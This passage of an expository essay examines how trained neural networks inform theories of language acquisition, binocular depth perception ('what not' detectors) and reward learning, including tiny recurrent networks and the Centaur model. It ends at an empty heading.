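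In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) thinks this dismissal may be premature. He argues that language models can serve as idealised learners. Researchers can control exactly what a model reads, then intervene on its activations to see what it has learned. Together, these methods could constrain theories of both linguistic competence and acquisition. He calls the available evidence tentative and wants linguists and computer scientists to work on it together.

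The agreement circuit supports part of his case. Analysis of the network's units showed that it had a working method for one long-range dependency but nowhere to store a second. A list of the network's errors wouldn't have shown whether it lacked a rule or had one and ran out of memory. The distinction between competence and performance raises this kind of question, and the analysis helped to answer it. A linguist can still reply that the answer is about the network, not a speaker of Italian.

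Language acquisition is a harder test, because most language models are trained on far more text than any child hears. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the filler–gap experiment on a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has encountered by age 12. They compared questions with topicalisation at 19 stages of training, using the same measure of effect as Arora and colleagues.

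By the end, the model had a partly shared mechanism for questions and topicalisation. The effect was 10.56 within questions and 9.79 within topicalisation, but only 7.82 when the direction learned from topicalisation was applied to questions, and 6.21 the other way round. Topicalisation, the rarer construction, therefore transferred better to questions than questions did to topicalisation. Desai and Nair had predicted the opposite, based on how common each construction is. The difference disappeared in versions of the model with more training.

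The mechanism also developed late. After 10 million words, the input of a child between two and five, the effect was about 3. It passed 8, which Desai and Nair count as strong, after about 50 million words. Children, by contrast, show some sensitivity to fillers and gaps at around 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that models of language learning need language-specific biases as well as general statistical learning.

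The late timing is good evidence that this model doesn't learn as children do, but weaker evidence for a bias specific to language. The model learned from text alone, while children also hear speech, see what people are talking about and take part in conversations. A different general-purpose learner might also need fewer words. If any network without built-in grammar learned the shared mechanism from what a toddler hears, that would show that learning it doesn't require an innate grammar.

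Linguists can use the animacy result without resolving that dispute. People process a sentence more easily after one with a similar structure, and more easily still if the two share words. Psychologists could have people read a question and then a cleft, and test whether the question helps more when both fillers are animate than when only one is. If it does, the standard account of fillers and gaps will have to explain why animacy matters.

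## How a network judges depth from two images

Lakretz and colleagues could compare their grammar network with people's errors, but they had no recordings of the brain cells involved. Researchers who study depth vision can make both comparisons, because physiologists have recorded from many single cells in the part of the brain that combines signals from the two eyes.

The eyes see a scene from slightly different places, so an object's image usually falls at a different horizontal position in each eye. This difference, called disparity, varies with the object's distance, and stereopsis is the ability to judge depth from it.

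### Matching features between the eyes

To measure a disparity, it seems the brain must first find the points in the two images that come from the same object. Researchers call this the correspondence problem. It is hard because the edge of a leaf in the left image may resemble dozens of edges in the right image, and all but one are false matches. The usual solution is to shift one image sideways against the other, measure how well they agree at each shift, and take the best shift as the disparity.

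The disparity energy model, which Ohzawa, DeAngelis and Freeman introduced in 1990, describes how cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) might judge depth from two images. Each simple cell has a receptive field in each eye, a small patch of the image where it responds to a particular pattern of light and dark. The cell adds the signals from the two eyes and squares the total. A complex cell combines the outputs of several simple cells that prefer the same disparity, and the brain can estimate depth by finding the most active complex cell.

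The main puzzle for this theory is that many V1 cells have receptive fields of different shapes in the two eyes, a difference known as a phase disparity. A cell that detected the same feature in both eyes should have the same receptive field in each, perhaps with a sideways shift, which physiologists call a position disparity. Cells with phase disparities respond best to pairs of images that no single object could produce.

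Another problem comes from anticorrelated dot patterns, in which every bright dot in one eye corresponds to a dark dot in the other. This never happens with a real object. V1 complex cells still respond to the disparity of these patterns, but more weakly and in reverse, so disparities that normally excite a cell suppress it. The energy model predicts the reversal, but it needs extra stages to explain the weakening. People can also judge depth from features that have no match because only one eye sees them, such as a strip of wall that a nearby object hides from the other eye.

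### A network with 28 filters

In *“What Not” Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth*, Goncalves and Welchman (2017) first simulated simple cells viewing 100,000 random dot patterns and calculated how much information, by Claude Shannon's measure, each cell's response gave about the disparity. A cell with a phase disparity gave more information than one with a position disparity, and was most informative at disparities other than the one that excited it most. In groups of five cells, hybrids of the two kinds gave the most information. The odd receptive fields therefore look useful if the aim is to tell depths apart rather than to find matching features.

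To test whether experience of natural images would produce cells like these, Goncalves and Welchman trained a small network. They took 100 photographs with known depths, generated left-eye and right-eye views, and cut out 38,000 pairs of patches, each 30 pixels square. They used 26,600 pairs to adjust the weights and 5,700 to check progress during training, and kept the other 5,700 for testing.

The network has 28 binocular filters, each with one grid of weights for the left image and another for the right. It applies every filter at many positions in the patch, adds the left and right results, and replaces negative totals with zero. Goncalves and Welchman call the units that do this "simple units". The network then keeps the largest activation in each small neighbourhood and passes these values to two output units, one for "near" and one for "far". Its answer is the output with the higher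 activation.

Each filter started out identical for the two eyes, so any difference between the eyes came from training. The trained network classified 99.23 per cent of new image pairs correctly. Its filters looked much like the receptive fields of V1 simple cells, except that they were all vertical, while real cells prefer many orientations. Only three of the 28 filters had a position disparity without a phase disparity, and almost all the others were hybrids, with both kinds of disparity.

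### How a mismatch counts against a depth

The network combines its units according to a simple rule based on the cross-correlation of each unit's left-eye and right-eye filters. This is calculated by sliding the right-eye filter sideways across the left-eye filter and, at each shift, multiplying the overlapping weights and adding the products.

If the total is positive at the shift that corresponds to a near object, the unit responds most strongly when the two images agree at that shift. Its activity is then evidence for "near", so the near output should give it a positive weight. If the total is negative, the unit responds most strongly when one eye sees light where the other sees dark at that shift. This is evidence against "near", so the weight should be negative. The trained network's weights followed this rule closely, with a correlation of about 0.9.

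A made-up example with two units illustrates the rule. Each eye's image is a row of three spots, where grey counts as 0, bright as 1 and dark as −1. An object appears in the middle spot of the left image. In the right image, it appears in the left spot if it is near and in the right spot if it is far.

Both units start with the value of the middle spot in the left image. Unit A adds the left spot of the right image and subtracts that image's right spot, while unit B subtracts the left spot and adds the right. Negative totals become 0. By the rule above, unit A gets a weight of 1 to the near output and −1 to the far output, and unit B gets the reverse.

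| Illustration: what the eyes receive | Unit A | Unit B | Near output | Far output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bright near spot | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| A bright far spot | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| A near spot, bright in the left eye and dark in the right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| A spot three times as bright, in the left eye only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For the bright near spot, unit A receives 1 from each eye, while unit B receives 1 from the left eye and −1 from the right. The outputs are correct, although neither unit has the same pattern in both eyes.

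The last row shows why negative evidence helps. If the near output only added unit A's activity, the very bright spot in one eye would score 3, more than the 2 from a real near spot. Subtracting unit B's activity cancels this false signal. Goncalves and Welchman call this use of mismatches proscription and the units that supply it "what not" detectors. In the network, as in the example, a unit's activity can be evidence for one depth and against another.

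They also derived the rule mathematically. Treat each unit's activity rᵢ as a noisy reading that varies around its average response to disparity δ. Assume that the noise has a bell-shaped distribution, is equally large for every unit and is independent between units. The probability of all the readings together is then the product of their separate probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. If the units cover the range of disparities evenly, the only part of the sum that depends on δ is each unit's activity times its average response at δ. That average response follows the cross-correlation cᵢ(δ) of the unit's two filters, so, apart from constants,

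log L(δ) = r₁c₁(δ) + r₂c₂(δ) + … + rₙcₙ(δ)

where L(δ) is the likelihood of disparity δ given the activity of the n units. The derivation squares each unit's total, whereas the network only removes negative totals, so it describes the network approximately. Goncalves and Welchman also built a version with nine kinds of simple unit directly from the formula, without training. It responded to anticorrelated dots much as V1 complex cells do, with reversed and weakened tuning.

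### Tests on the trained network

Goncalves and Welchman tested the network on random dot patterns, which it had never seen in training. It got 99.93 per cent of the ordinary, correlated patterns right, but only 8.83 per cent of the anticorrelated ones. It reported the opposite depth for the other 91 per cent or so of the anticorrelated patterns.

The units' activity explained both the reversal and the weakening. Units with positive weights to the correct output were about as active with anticorrelated dots as with ordinary dots, but units with negative weights were much more active. Suppression therefore exceeded excitation, which reversed the output's response. The response was also weaker because the difference between excitation and suppression was smaller than with ordinary dots. The weakening was close to that in one set of recordings from macaque V1 and less close to that in another.

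To test whether the network depended on matching features, the researchers removed the seven filters with the smallest phase disparities, which came closest to detecting the same pattern in both eyes. Accuracy on the dot patterns remained at 99.97 per cent. Removing seven filters at random usually lowered accuracy considerably, and had only a 3.8 per cent chance of leaving it higher than removing the matching filters did.

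The comparison with random removals matters because a network with spare capacity might survive the loss of any seven filters. It shows that this network relied less on the matching filters than on the others. Goncalves and Welchman explain that the matching filters had little weight in the network's outputs. However, the ablation doesn't separate the contributions of positive and negative evidence, because the remaining hybrid filters supply both.

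The researchers also adjusted random images step by step to find the pair that activated each output most. Each resulting pair showed the same edge in both images, shifted sideways from one to the other, as a real object's edge would be. The outputs therefore respond most strongly to images that a real object could produce, although most of the filters feeding into them do not. Removing the seven matching filters hardly changed these images, while removing hybrid filters with large weights made them unrealistic.

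Goncalves and Welchman applied the network across a larger image in which a central target had no disparity and a dark strip on each side of it was visible to only one eye. Near the edges, the network's outputs matched the depth order that people see. They also tried a repeating striped pattern that people can see at either of two depths. The network's outputs indicated no clear depth, but when a change in background brightness favoured one interpretation, the outputs near the edges shifted to match it. Goncalves and Welchman say that the network did not reproduce what people see in these cases, but it produced signals at the edges that later stages of vision could use to fill in the rest.

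### Whether the account came from the network

According to Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019) in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Goncalves and Welchman discovered a surprising strategy by tracing the strength and sign of the trained network's weights. The network mainly used negative weights to suppress incorrect matches, rather than positive weights to find correct ones. Storrs and Kriegeskorte think that this "substantially changes our understanding" of the correspondence problem.

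The original paper presents it differently. It begins with the information calculation, which already favours hybrid cells, and then introduces the network to test the idea that V1 cells suit this purpose. It also describes a mixture of positive and negative evidence, rather than a mainly negative strategy. Papers don't always present ideas in the order they arose, so the researchers may have trained the network before they developed the argument.

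Part of the idea was also older than the network. In 2007, Jenny Read and Bruce Cumming proposed that cells tuned to impossible images help the brain reject false matches. They suggested that position disparities carry information about depth, and that phase disparities help choose between candidates when the position signals are ambiguous. Goncalves and Welchman's model instead combines the activity of all the cells in one weighted sum.

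Two findings did come from studying the network. Goncalves and Welchman noticed the relation between filters and output weights in the trained network before they showed why it would be optimal. They also explained the weakened response to anticorrelated dots by following activity through the weights. Storrs and Kriegeskorte are right about these two findings.

The negative weights are less informative than they look. The network's choice depends only on the difference between its two outputs, so subtracting 1 from "near" has the same effect as adding 1 to "far". No test of the network's decisions could distinguish suppressing one answer from exciting the other. The output weights also started at zero, and training changed the two outputs' weights by equal and opposite amounts. Every connection that came to excite one output therefore had a counterpart that suppressed the other, whatever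 the filters looked like.

Training determined the shapes of the filters and how strongly each one counted for or against each depth. It could have produced matching filters with large weights but didn't. In a brain, exciting one cell and suppressing another are separate events that physiologists can record. The network can therefore show that mismatched filters are good for judging depth, but the claim that the brain uses them to suppress unlikely depths needs evidence from brains.

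### Black dots and white dots

One of the network's results concerned a 1995 finding about people. Harris and Parker showed observers dot patterns with one half nearer than the other, and gave every dot some random disparity to make the task hard. Observers did better when half the dots were black and half white than when all were the same colour, as if they were using about twice as many dots. Harris and Parker suggested that the brain handles bright and dark features separately, which would halve the number of false matches.

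Goncalves and Welchman's network showed the same advantage, which closely matched the human data in size. They argued that mixed colours produce more mismatches at the wrong depth, and so more evidence against it. They reported that mixed dots increased both the excitation of the correct output and the suppression of the incorrect one. But the network has only two outputs, with opposite weights, so these are the same change.

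*The psychophysics of stereopsis can be explained without invoking independent ON and OFF channels* (Read and Cumming, 2019) gives a simpler explanation. The experimenters had made the patterns without letting dots overlap, so the two eyes' images were less correlated when all the dots were the same colour, even with the same amount of random disparity.

For example, suppose each eye's image has ten positions. Three have the same dot in both eyes, one has a dot only in the left eye, one has a dot only in the right eye, and five are grey in both. If dots are equally likely to be black or white, their average brightness equals the grey background, so a dot paired with background contributes nothing to the correlation, which is 0.75 on average. If all the dots are white, the average brightness is above grey. A dot paired with background then combines a value above the average with one below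 it, which lowers the correlation to 0.58.

When dots can overlap, more of the unmatched dots in one eye line up with a dot in the other. Read and Cumming proved that the correlation is then the same on average for mixed and single colours. Read and colleagues had already found in 2011 that people's advantage disappears when dots can overlap, but had not realised why.

Read and Cumming then tested the standard energy model on noisy patterns without overlap. They compared two simple cells, one tuned to the correct disparity and one to the opposite disparity. Each cell had the same receptive field shape in both eyes. The correctly tuned cell was more active for 73 per cent of mixed patterns and 63 per cent of single-colour ones. With two complex cells, the figures were 83 and 70 per cent. Human observers show a comparable advantage for mixed patterns.

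The polarity result therefore doesn't support "what not" detectors over the theory they were meant to improve. The network shows the effect, and its units may produce it the way Goncalves and Welchman describe, but a model with no mismatched cells also shows the effect. Read and Cumming regard the network as a generalised energy model, with more units and activations that grow in proportion to a positive total rather than to its square.

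### Inhibition in the human brain

In *Proscription supports robust perceptual integration by suppression in human visual cortex*, Rideaux and Welchman (2018) looked for signs of proscription in people by studying how they judge the slant of a surface from disparity and texture together. When the two cues roughly agree, combining them gives a more precise judgement. When they conflict strongly, a compromise may match neither cue, and it is better to use the more reliable one.

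The researchers built a new model in which many units respond best when the cues disagree. These units suppress the compromise between the cues when the conflict is large. The researchers set the weights from these units with a cosine function instead of learning them from images, so the model tests the general idea and not the trained network from 2017.

In the model, stronger suppression improved judgements when the cues conflicted, but made no difference when they agreed or when only one was present. Rideaux and Welchman then measured GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical, in 18 people, focusing on V3B/KO, an area that earlier brain scans had linked to combining depth cues. People with more GABA there were better at judging surfaces with conflicting cues (r = 0.75), but GABA was unrelated to their performance when the cues agreed.

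The researchers found no significant relation with GABA in V1, but the correlation was 0.40, and with only 14 participants it is hard to tell whether V1 differs from V3B/KO. The scans also averaged over a 3 × 3 × 2 centimetre block of tissue, which includes neighbouring visual areas.

Next, the researchers passed a weak electric current through the scalp over V3B/KO in 12 people. Current in one direction made judgements worse with two cues but not with one, and the effect appeared again in a new group. But the current also impaired judgements when the two cues agreed, which weaker suppression alone would not do in the model. The researchers could account for this by having the current affect both excitation and inhibition in the model. They fitted these two effects to the other conditions and predicted the results for conflicting cues fairly well.

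The model was less accurate about how much people relied on the better cue. It gave that cue a weight of 0.87, while people gave it 0.53 on average, close to an even split. Rideaux and Welchman suggest that people saw the textured surfaces as less slanted than intended, which would have reduced the conflict.

These experiments are decent evidence that inhibition helps people handle conflicting cues. They don't show that the inhibition comes from cells tuned to impossible combinations, because a chemical measurement averaged over many cells can't identify which cells are involved. Recordings from monkeys provide more direct evidence. Goncalves and Welchman cite work showing that V1 cells receive both excitation and suppression from the two eyes, with suppression arriving about 7 milliseconds later. They argue that such a short delay fits one extra connection within V1 better than a signal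 returning from a higher area.

### What people see in anticorrelated patterns

The network almost always reverses the depth of anticorrelated dots, but people usually don't. Earlier studies found that people see no depth when a whole pattern is anticorrelated, even after extensive training. *Robust natural depth for anticorrelated random dot stereogram for edge stimuli* (Hibbard and Asher, 2022) tested patterns in which an anticorrelated region lay next to an ordinary one. It used two layouts, a circle surrounded by a ring and two rectangles that met at a horizontal edge.

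With the rectangles, observers tended to see the anticorrelated region at its correct depth. When the patterns appeared for 80 milliseconds, observers judged the depth correctly 70 per cent of the time with the rectangles and 47 per cent with the circle, which is no better than chance. When the patterns stayed on for 700 milliseconds, observers saw weakly reversed depth in the circle but still saw the correct depth with the rectangles. Each experiment had only three observers, including Hibbard, but the difference between the two layouts repeated an earlier finding.

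These observers compared one region with another, while the network classified small patches separately, so the tests were not equivalent. Even so, the network's answers can't be used to predict what people see. Goncalves and Welchman compared its response to anticorrelated dots with that of V1 cells, which it matches well. The energy model also reverses its response to these dots, so it too needs later stages to explain perception.

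Hibbard and Asher discuss two candidates for those stages, neither of which the network has. One is a separate channel that responds to differences in contrast, regardless of which parts are light and which are dark. It would give the correct depth for anticorrelated dots, but it compares separate regions poorly, which might explain why it helps with a single edge and not with a circle. The other is feedback from higher areas, which might reject the reversed depth because the two images don't agree.

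### Whether the theory changed

Goncalves and Welchman concluded that the network extracts depth without explicitly solving the correspondence problem. Whether that is right depends on what counts as solving it. Read (2023), in *Stereopsis without correspondence*, distinguishes several grades of correspondence detector. An ideal detector measures only how well two patches match. A strong detector also responds to other properties, such as contrast, but always responds less to a mismatched pair than to equally effective matching pairs. A weak detector responds more to matching patches on average, but not in every case. Simple cells in the energy model are weak detectors, and a complex cell that combines many of them comes closer to being a strong detector.

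By these definitions, the network's outputs detect correspondence to some degree, because they respond much more to patterns that match at their preferred depth than to patterns that don't. They do this by combining filters that mostly don't detect matches themselves. The finding is therefore about how a system can compute correspondence from such filters, which is close to what Read says about combining simple cells.

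Read also describes simpler vision that does work without correspondence. Her examples are inspired by the praying mantis, which turns its head towards prey and strikes when the prey is close enough. In one model, each unit adds signals from the two eyes and represents a direction to turn. She trained it on 100,000 simulated scenes to turn towards the nearest of four objects. Its units respond no more to matching images than to mismatched ones, even on average, but the model can still favour nearer targets. In another model, a single binocular cell triggers the strike. Neither model produces a map of depth across the scene.

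Read still describes human stereopsis as solving the correspondence problem. In her account, V1 makes local comparisons, and later areas use the wider scene to remove false matches and build a map of depth. A repeating grating shows why the later stages are needed. V1 cells respond to every disparity at which its stripes line up, but people see it only at the depth that its edges indicate. The 2017 network models the local comparisons, and Goncalves and Welchman, like Read, left completing the scene to other processes.

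By 2023, the main theory had changed less than Storrs and Kriegeskorte suggested. Goncalves and Welchman had given physiologists a precise account of what mismatched cells could contribute and a testable prediction. If the brain uses their formula, anticorrelated dots should make ordinary dots harder to see, and the effect should be strongest when both have the same disparity.

The clearest change was to the evidence about black and white dots. People judge depth better when a pattern mixes the two colours. Read and colleagues tested energy models on noise-free patterns in 2011 and wrongly concluded that the models couldn't explain this advantage. Goncalves and Welchman ran their network on noisy patterns like those people had seen, and it showed the same advantage. Read and Cumming then looked for the reason and found a flaw in the patterns, which removed the main evidence that human stereopsis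 processes bright and dark features separately. They learned this from the network's answers, without needing to know what its units do.

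## What small networks fitted to choices show about learning from reward

In the earlier cases, researchers trained a network on a task and sometimes then asked whether people or animals do it the same way. They can also train a network on behaviour, so that it predicts what one monkey or person will choose next, including mistakes. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) did this for learning from reward, using networks that often had only one to four units. A single graph can show everything the smallest of these networks does.

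### Learning which option pays

The simplest of the tasks was reversal learning, in which a monkey chooses between two options on every trial. One option pays out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. Between trials 30 and 50 of an 80-trial block, the odds swap without warning. The monkey therefore has to keep learning, but it shouldn't abandon a good option after one failure.

The standard explanation comes from reinforcement learning, in which the learner keeps an estimate of each option's value and corrects it after every choice:

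new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The reward is 1 or 0, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The higher an option's value compared with the other's, the more likely the learner is to choose it.

A Bayesian model instead assumes that the animal knows one option is currently better, and it estimates the probability that this is option 1. A reward from option 1 raises an estimate of 0.5 to 0.7, but raises an estimate of 0.1 only to 0.21. An unrewarded choice of option 2 has exactly the same effect as a rewarded choice of option 1, because both are evidence that option 1 is better.

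In the two-stage task, each option usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and the places differ in how often they give a reward. Suppose an animal chooses option 1, reaches the place it rarely leads to, and finds a reward there. A "model-free" learner then favours option 1, because choosing it was followed by a reward. A "model-based" learner takes into account where each option usually leads, so it favours option 2, which leads to the rewarded place more often.

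Researchers have extended these models with forgetting, biases and perseveration (a tendency to repeat a choice whether or not it was rewarded). Ji-An and colleagues argue that adjusting models by hand lets the researcher's subjective judgment influence them, and that fitted networks largely avoid this problem.

### Networks against classical models

On each trial, the network receives the last choice, the place it led to and the reward, then updates its units and gives a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts the weights to make the subject's real choices as probable as possible. The units have gates, as in the network that tracks grammatical number, but here a single gate z sets the mix of old and proposed activation. The change in activation is (1 − z) × (proposed activation − old activation). This has the same form as the reinforcement-learning rule, with 1 − z as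 the learning rate. But the network recomputes both z and the proposed activation on every trial, partly from the old activation, so both can vary between trials.

The researchers analysed eight existing datasets:

| Task | Subjects | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys | 15,500 in total |
| Reversal learning | 10 mice | 67,009 in total |
| Two-stage | 4 rats | 33,957 in total |
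| Two-stage | 10 mice | 133,974 in total |
| Two-stage, with routes that also change | 17 mice | 230,237 in total |
| Three options with reversals | 1,010 people | 160 each |
| Four options with drifting rewards | 918 people | 150 each |
| Two-stage, with a choice at both stages | 1,961 people | about 200 each |

The researchers compared the networks with more than 30 classical models on the animals' choices and more than ten on the people's. They matched models by how many quantities each carries from one trial to the next, so they compared a one-unit network with models that store one value. A network with one or two units still has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while a classical model has 2 to 10. Extra parameters make it easier to fit noise, so the researchers scored every model on trials they had not used to train it.

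The networks beat all the classical models that carried the same number of quantities, though Ji-An and colleagues say that some of the gains were small. For the animals, larger networks did no better than tiny ones. Two units were enough for reversal learning and the ordinary two-stage task, and four were enough for the version with changing routes. Fitting the people's choices took between 5 and 20 units.

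The networks also need a lot of data. They overtook the classical models only after 500 to 3,000 trials per subject. People in these experiments made at most about 200 choices, so the researchers first trained a larger "teacher" network on everyone's choices, then trained a small network for each person to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for that person. This helps because a probability of 0.8 is more informative than a single choice. For one mouse, this method cut the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. However, an individual's network may include habits that the teacher learned from other people.

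### One trial on the graph

To interpret a one-unit network, Ji-An and colleagues express its choice probabilities as a preference, L, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of option 1's probability to option 2's. At L = 0 the two options are equally likely, and at L = 1 the chance of option 1 is 73 per cent. They then draw a graph called a phase portrait, which plots the change in preference over a trial against the preference before it, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and outcome.

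A simple reinforcement-learning model, in which the two options' values are always opposite, draws straight lines:

change in L = α × (L* − L)

L* is the preference the model would settle on if the same choice and outcome kept recurring. Suppose α = 0.3, L* is 3 for a rewarded choice of option 1 and 0 for an unrewarded one, and L is currently 1. If the animal chooses option 1 and gets a reward, L changes by 0.3 × (3 − 1) = 0.6, and the chance of choosing option 1 next time rises from 73 to 83 per cent. If it gets no reward, L changes by 0.3 × (0 − 1) = −0.3, and the chance falls from 73 to 67 per cent.

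Even when the line is curved, dividing the change by the distance left to L* gives a learning rate at each point. The last two columns below show a made-up curve for rewarded choices of option 1.

| L before the trial | Chance of option 1 | Change at a constant rate of 0.3 | Change on the curve | Learning rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
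| 1 | 73% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A learner like this one adjusts more when a reward is surprising than any constant learning rate allows.

The network fitted to one monkey behaved more like reinforcement learning than like the Bayesian model. Unrewarded trials moved its preference towards indifference, surprising rewards changed its preference a lot, and it didn't respond to a failure of one option as if the other had been rewarded. But it differed from the standard reinforcement learning model in three ways. Its lines were curved, which means its learning rate varied with its current preference. When its preference was strong, the effect of an unrewarded trial depended on which option the monkey had just chosen, which Ji-An and colleagues call state-dependent perseveration. Repeated rewards also produced a stronger preference for one option than for the other. None of the classical models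 Ji-An and colleagues tested had these features. Some of the patterns appeared in several animals, and others in only one.

### Larger networks

In networks with two units, the researchers could arrange the outputs so that each unit acted as the value of one option. When a choice went unrewarded, the chosen option's value drifted towards the other option's value, whereas conventional forgetting would make it fade towards zero.

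For example, suppose option 1 has a value of 0.2 and option 2 a value of 0.6, and the monkey tries option 1 without success. At a rate of 0.3, the standard rule lowers the value of option 1 to 0.14, so the monkey becomes less likely to try it again. If the value instead drifts towards option 2's, it rises to 0.32 and the monkey becomes more likely to do so. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a classical model, which then predicted the monkey's choices better than models with conventional forgetting did, and nearly as well as the two-unit network.

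In the two-stage task, a reward that followed a rare transition between stages moved the networks fitted to several rats and mice towards indifference instead of towards either option. Animals that showed more of this effect did better at the task (ρ = 0.62, p = 0.008). The networks fitted to humans also departed from the classical models in other ways. For example, an outcome could change the values of options the person didn't choose. Adding these mechanisms to the classical models improved their predictions.

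Researchers can use the same graphs to correct a mistaken account of how an artificial network learns. Ji-An and colleagues trained a 48-unit network to earn as much reward as possible in the two-stage task. Earlier researchers had concluded from summary statistics, such as how often a network repeats a choice after each kind of trial, that such networks use model-based reinforcement learning. The network's phase portrait instead looked like that of the Bayesian model, but with several parallel lines where exact Bayesian inference would give one, because traces of earlier trials distorted the calculation.

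### Checks with known learners

To check whether the fitting procedure produced the patterns by itself, Ji-An and colleagues simulated learners that followed a known reinforcement-learning or Bayesian rule, and fitted networks to their choices. The tiny networks predicted these choices as well as the true rule did, and the number of units in the best network matched the number of quantities the true rule stored. Networks with planted algorithms offer a similar check on other interpretability methods.

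In another check, Ji-An and colleagues trained a separate network to tell choices generated by the fitted networks from choices generated by a classical model, then applied it to the animals' real choices. They report that this supported the new patterns. The simulations show that the method can recover familiar kinds of rules. They are less informative about a learner that tracks something nobody thought to simulate, or one that changes over very long periods, which the researchers say their networks might miss.

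### What the researchers decided

The shape of each curve did come from the data. No one had to propose a varying learning rate before the network could show one, and this is a real advantage over comparing a list of models written in advance. But the researchers made many other decisions:

- They gave the networks the last choice, place and reward. Anything else that might affect an animal, such as tiredness, could enter only through its traces in the choices.
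- They used gated units, partly because the units' activations then contain everything the network remembers. They acknowledge that the equation for these units may limit which curves a very small network can draw.
- For one-unit networks fitted to animals, they switched to a design with separate weights for each combination of inputs, because it predicted better.
- They let performance on withheld trials determine the number of units, but they chose the statistical rule for deciding when another unit had helped.

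The researchers also took terms such as "value", "forgetting" and "perseveration" from the models that the networks were meant to replace. A two-unit network appears to store one value per option partly because the researchers connected each unit to one option. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the predefined constraints of tiny networks and similar methods limit what they can discover.

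The claim to reduce subjectivity is therefore fair for the update rule but too strong for the whole account. Other researchers are more explicit about combining theory with fitting. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* uses classical theory to choose a model's quantities and how they connect, and uses networks to learn the functions that link them.

### The same choices from different mechanisms

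A network can predict a monkey's choices without working as the monkey does. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) argue that researchers who compare networks with brains often overlook this. These researchers assume that if a model's outputs correlate with human behaviour or brain data, the model does what humans do, and they conclude from such a correlation that their model does so. The argument is valid, but the assumption is false. Researchers can defend the reverse claim, that the outputs of a model which does what humans do will correlate with human data, but inferring the mechanism from the correlation is then the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

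Guest and Martin illustrate this with two clocks that have identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both tell the time, but nobody could learn about the gears by opening the digital one. They add that researchers apply the faulty premise selectively. When a network misclassifies an image that no person would get wrong, researchers usually change the network and try again rather than conclude that it doesn't work like a person.

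*Exploring strategy differences between humans and monkeys with recurrent neural networks* (Tsuda, Richmond and Sejnowski, 2023) includes a memory task in which the subject sees a series of pictures and has to say whether the last matches the first. Monkeys' errors depend on how long ago they last saw the final picture, which suggests that they rely on recency. Partly trained networks made similar errors, but when Tsuda and colleagues examined a network's internal states, they found that it wasn't using recency. The errors came from the way training had so far organised those states.

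The argument applies to Ji-An and colleagues' results in different ways. A one-unit phase portrait summarizes outputs, because the preferences before and after a trial are choice probabilities on another scale. Any system with the same probabilities after every history would have the same portrait, whatever was inside it. The argument therefore doesn't undermine the varying learning rate, as long as it is taken to describe how the monkey's preferences change and not how its brain changes them.

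The drift between values is more open to doubt, because a network could store the difference between the two values and their sum instead of the values themselves. In the earlier example, the difference would go from −0.4 to −0.28 and the sum from 0.8 to 0.92. This network would make exactly the same choices as one that stored 0.2 and 0.6 and changed the first to 0.32, but none of its stored values would drift towards another. We can't tell the two apart by their outputs, just as we can't with the three networks that add in different ways.

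Ji-An and colleagues can reply that they are proposing an algorithm, not claiming that monkeys' brains contain gated units. They can also say that they reasoned in the direction Guest and Martin approve of. If monkeys follow the drift rule, a classical model with that rule should predict their choices better, and it did. A test on new animals would be stronger evidence, and a test on brain activity, which they suggest as a next step, would be stronger still.

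Some evidence suggests that such a step could work. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce behaviour in a cognitive task, including the characteristic errors that people and animals make. The networks' internal dynamics matched qualitative features that other researchers had reported in recordings from macaques. Matching errors is a stricter test than matching correct answers, although Tsuda and colleagues' networks show that even a match in errors can mislead.

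### Centaur

*Nature* published *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) on the same day as Ji-An and colleagues' paper, and Ji-An and Mattar were among its many authors. The team built Centaur, a much larger model of human choice, from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with about 70 billion weights. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments in plain English, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people, and fine-tuned the model to predict the choices.

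In all but one of the experiments compared, Centaur predicted the responses of people it had not seen better than specialised cognitive models did. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's actual responses was about 64 per cent, against 57 per cent for the specialised models (calculated from the reported log-likelihoods). It also predicted choices well when a two-stage task it had learned with a story about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets. It predicted people's choices in a new three-option task too, and did better than the original Llama on a logical reasoning test, a kind of problem that the researchers had kept out of its training.

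These predictions are impressive, but Centaur's account of any one choice is spread over billions of weights. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, compare such models to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions accurately from a false theory. They also cite criticisms that Centaur's predictions often diverge from what people do in well-known experiments, and that it sometimes predicts accurately without any information about the task, by relying on regularities in the sequence of choices. People can't do an experiment without knowing what the task is, so at least some of Centaur's success must come from a method people don't use.

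Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur against brain scans of people doing the two-stage task. Fine-tuning made its activations better at predicting the scans, although its training included no brain data. But the activations predict brain activity through a fitted mapping, much as a probe does, so the result shows that the model and the brain share information, not that they share a mechanism. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) extends the approach to smaller models and reports that fine-tuning on the same experiments consistently gives better predictions than other kinds of fine-tuning. Smaller models take less compute to study, but researchers still have to interpret them.

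### Searching for programs

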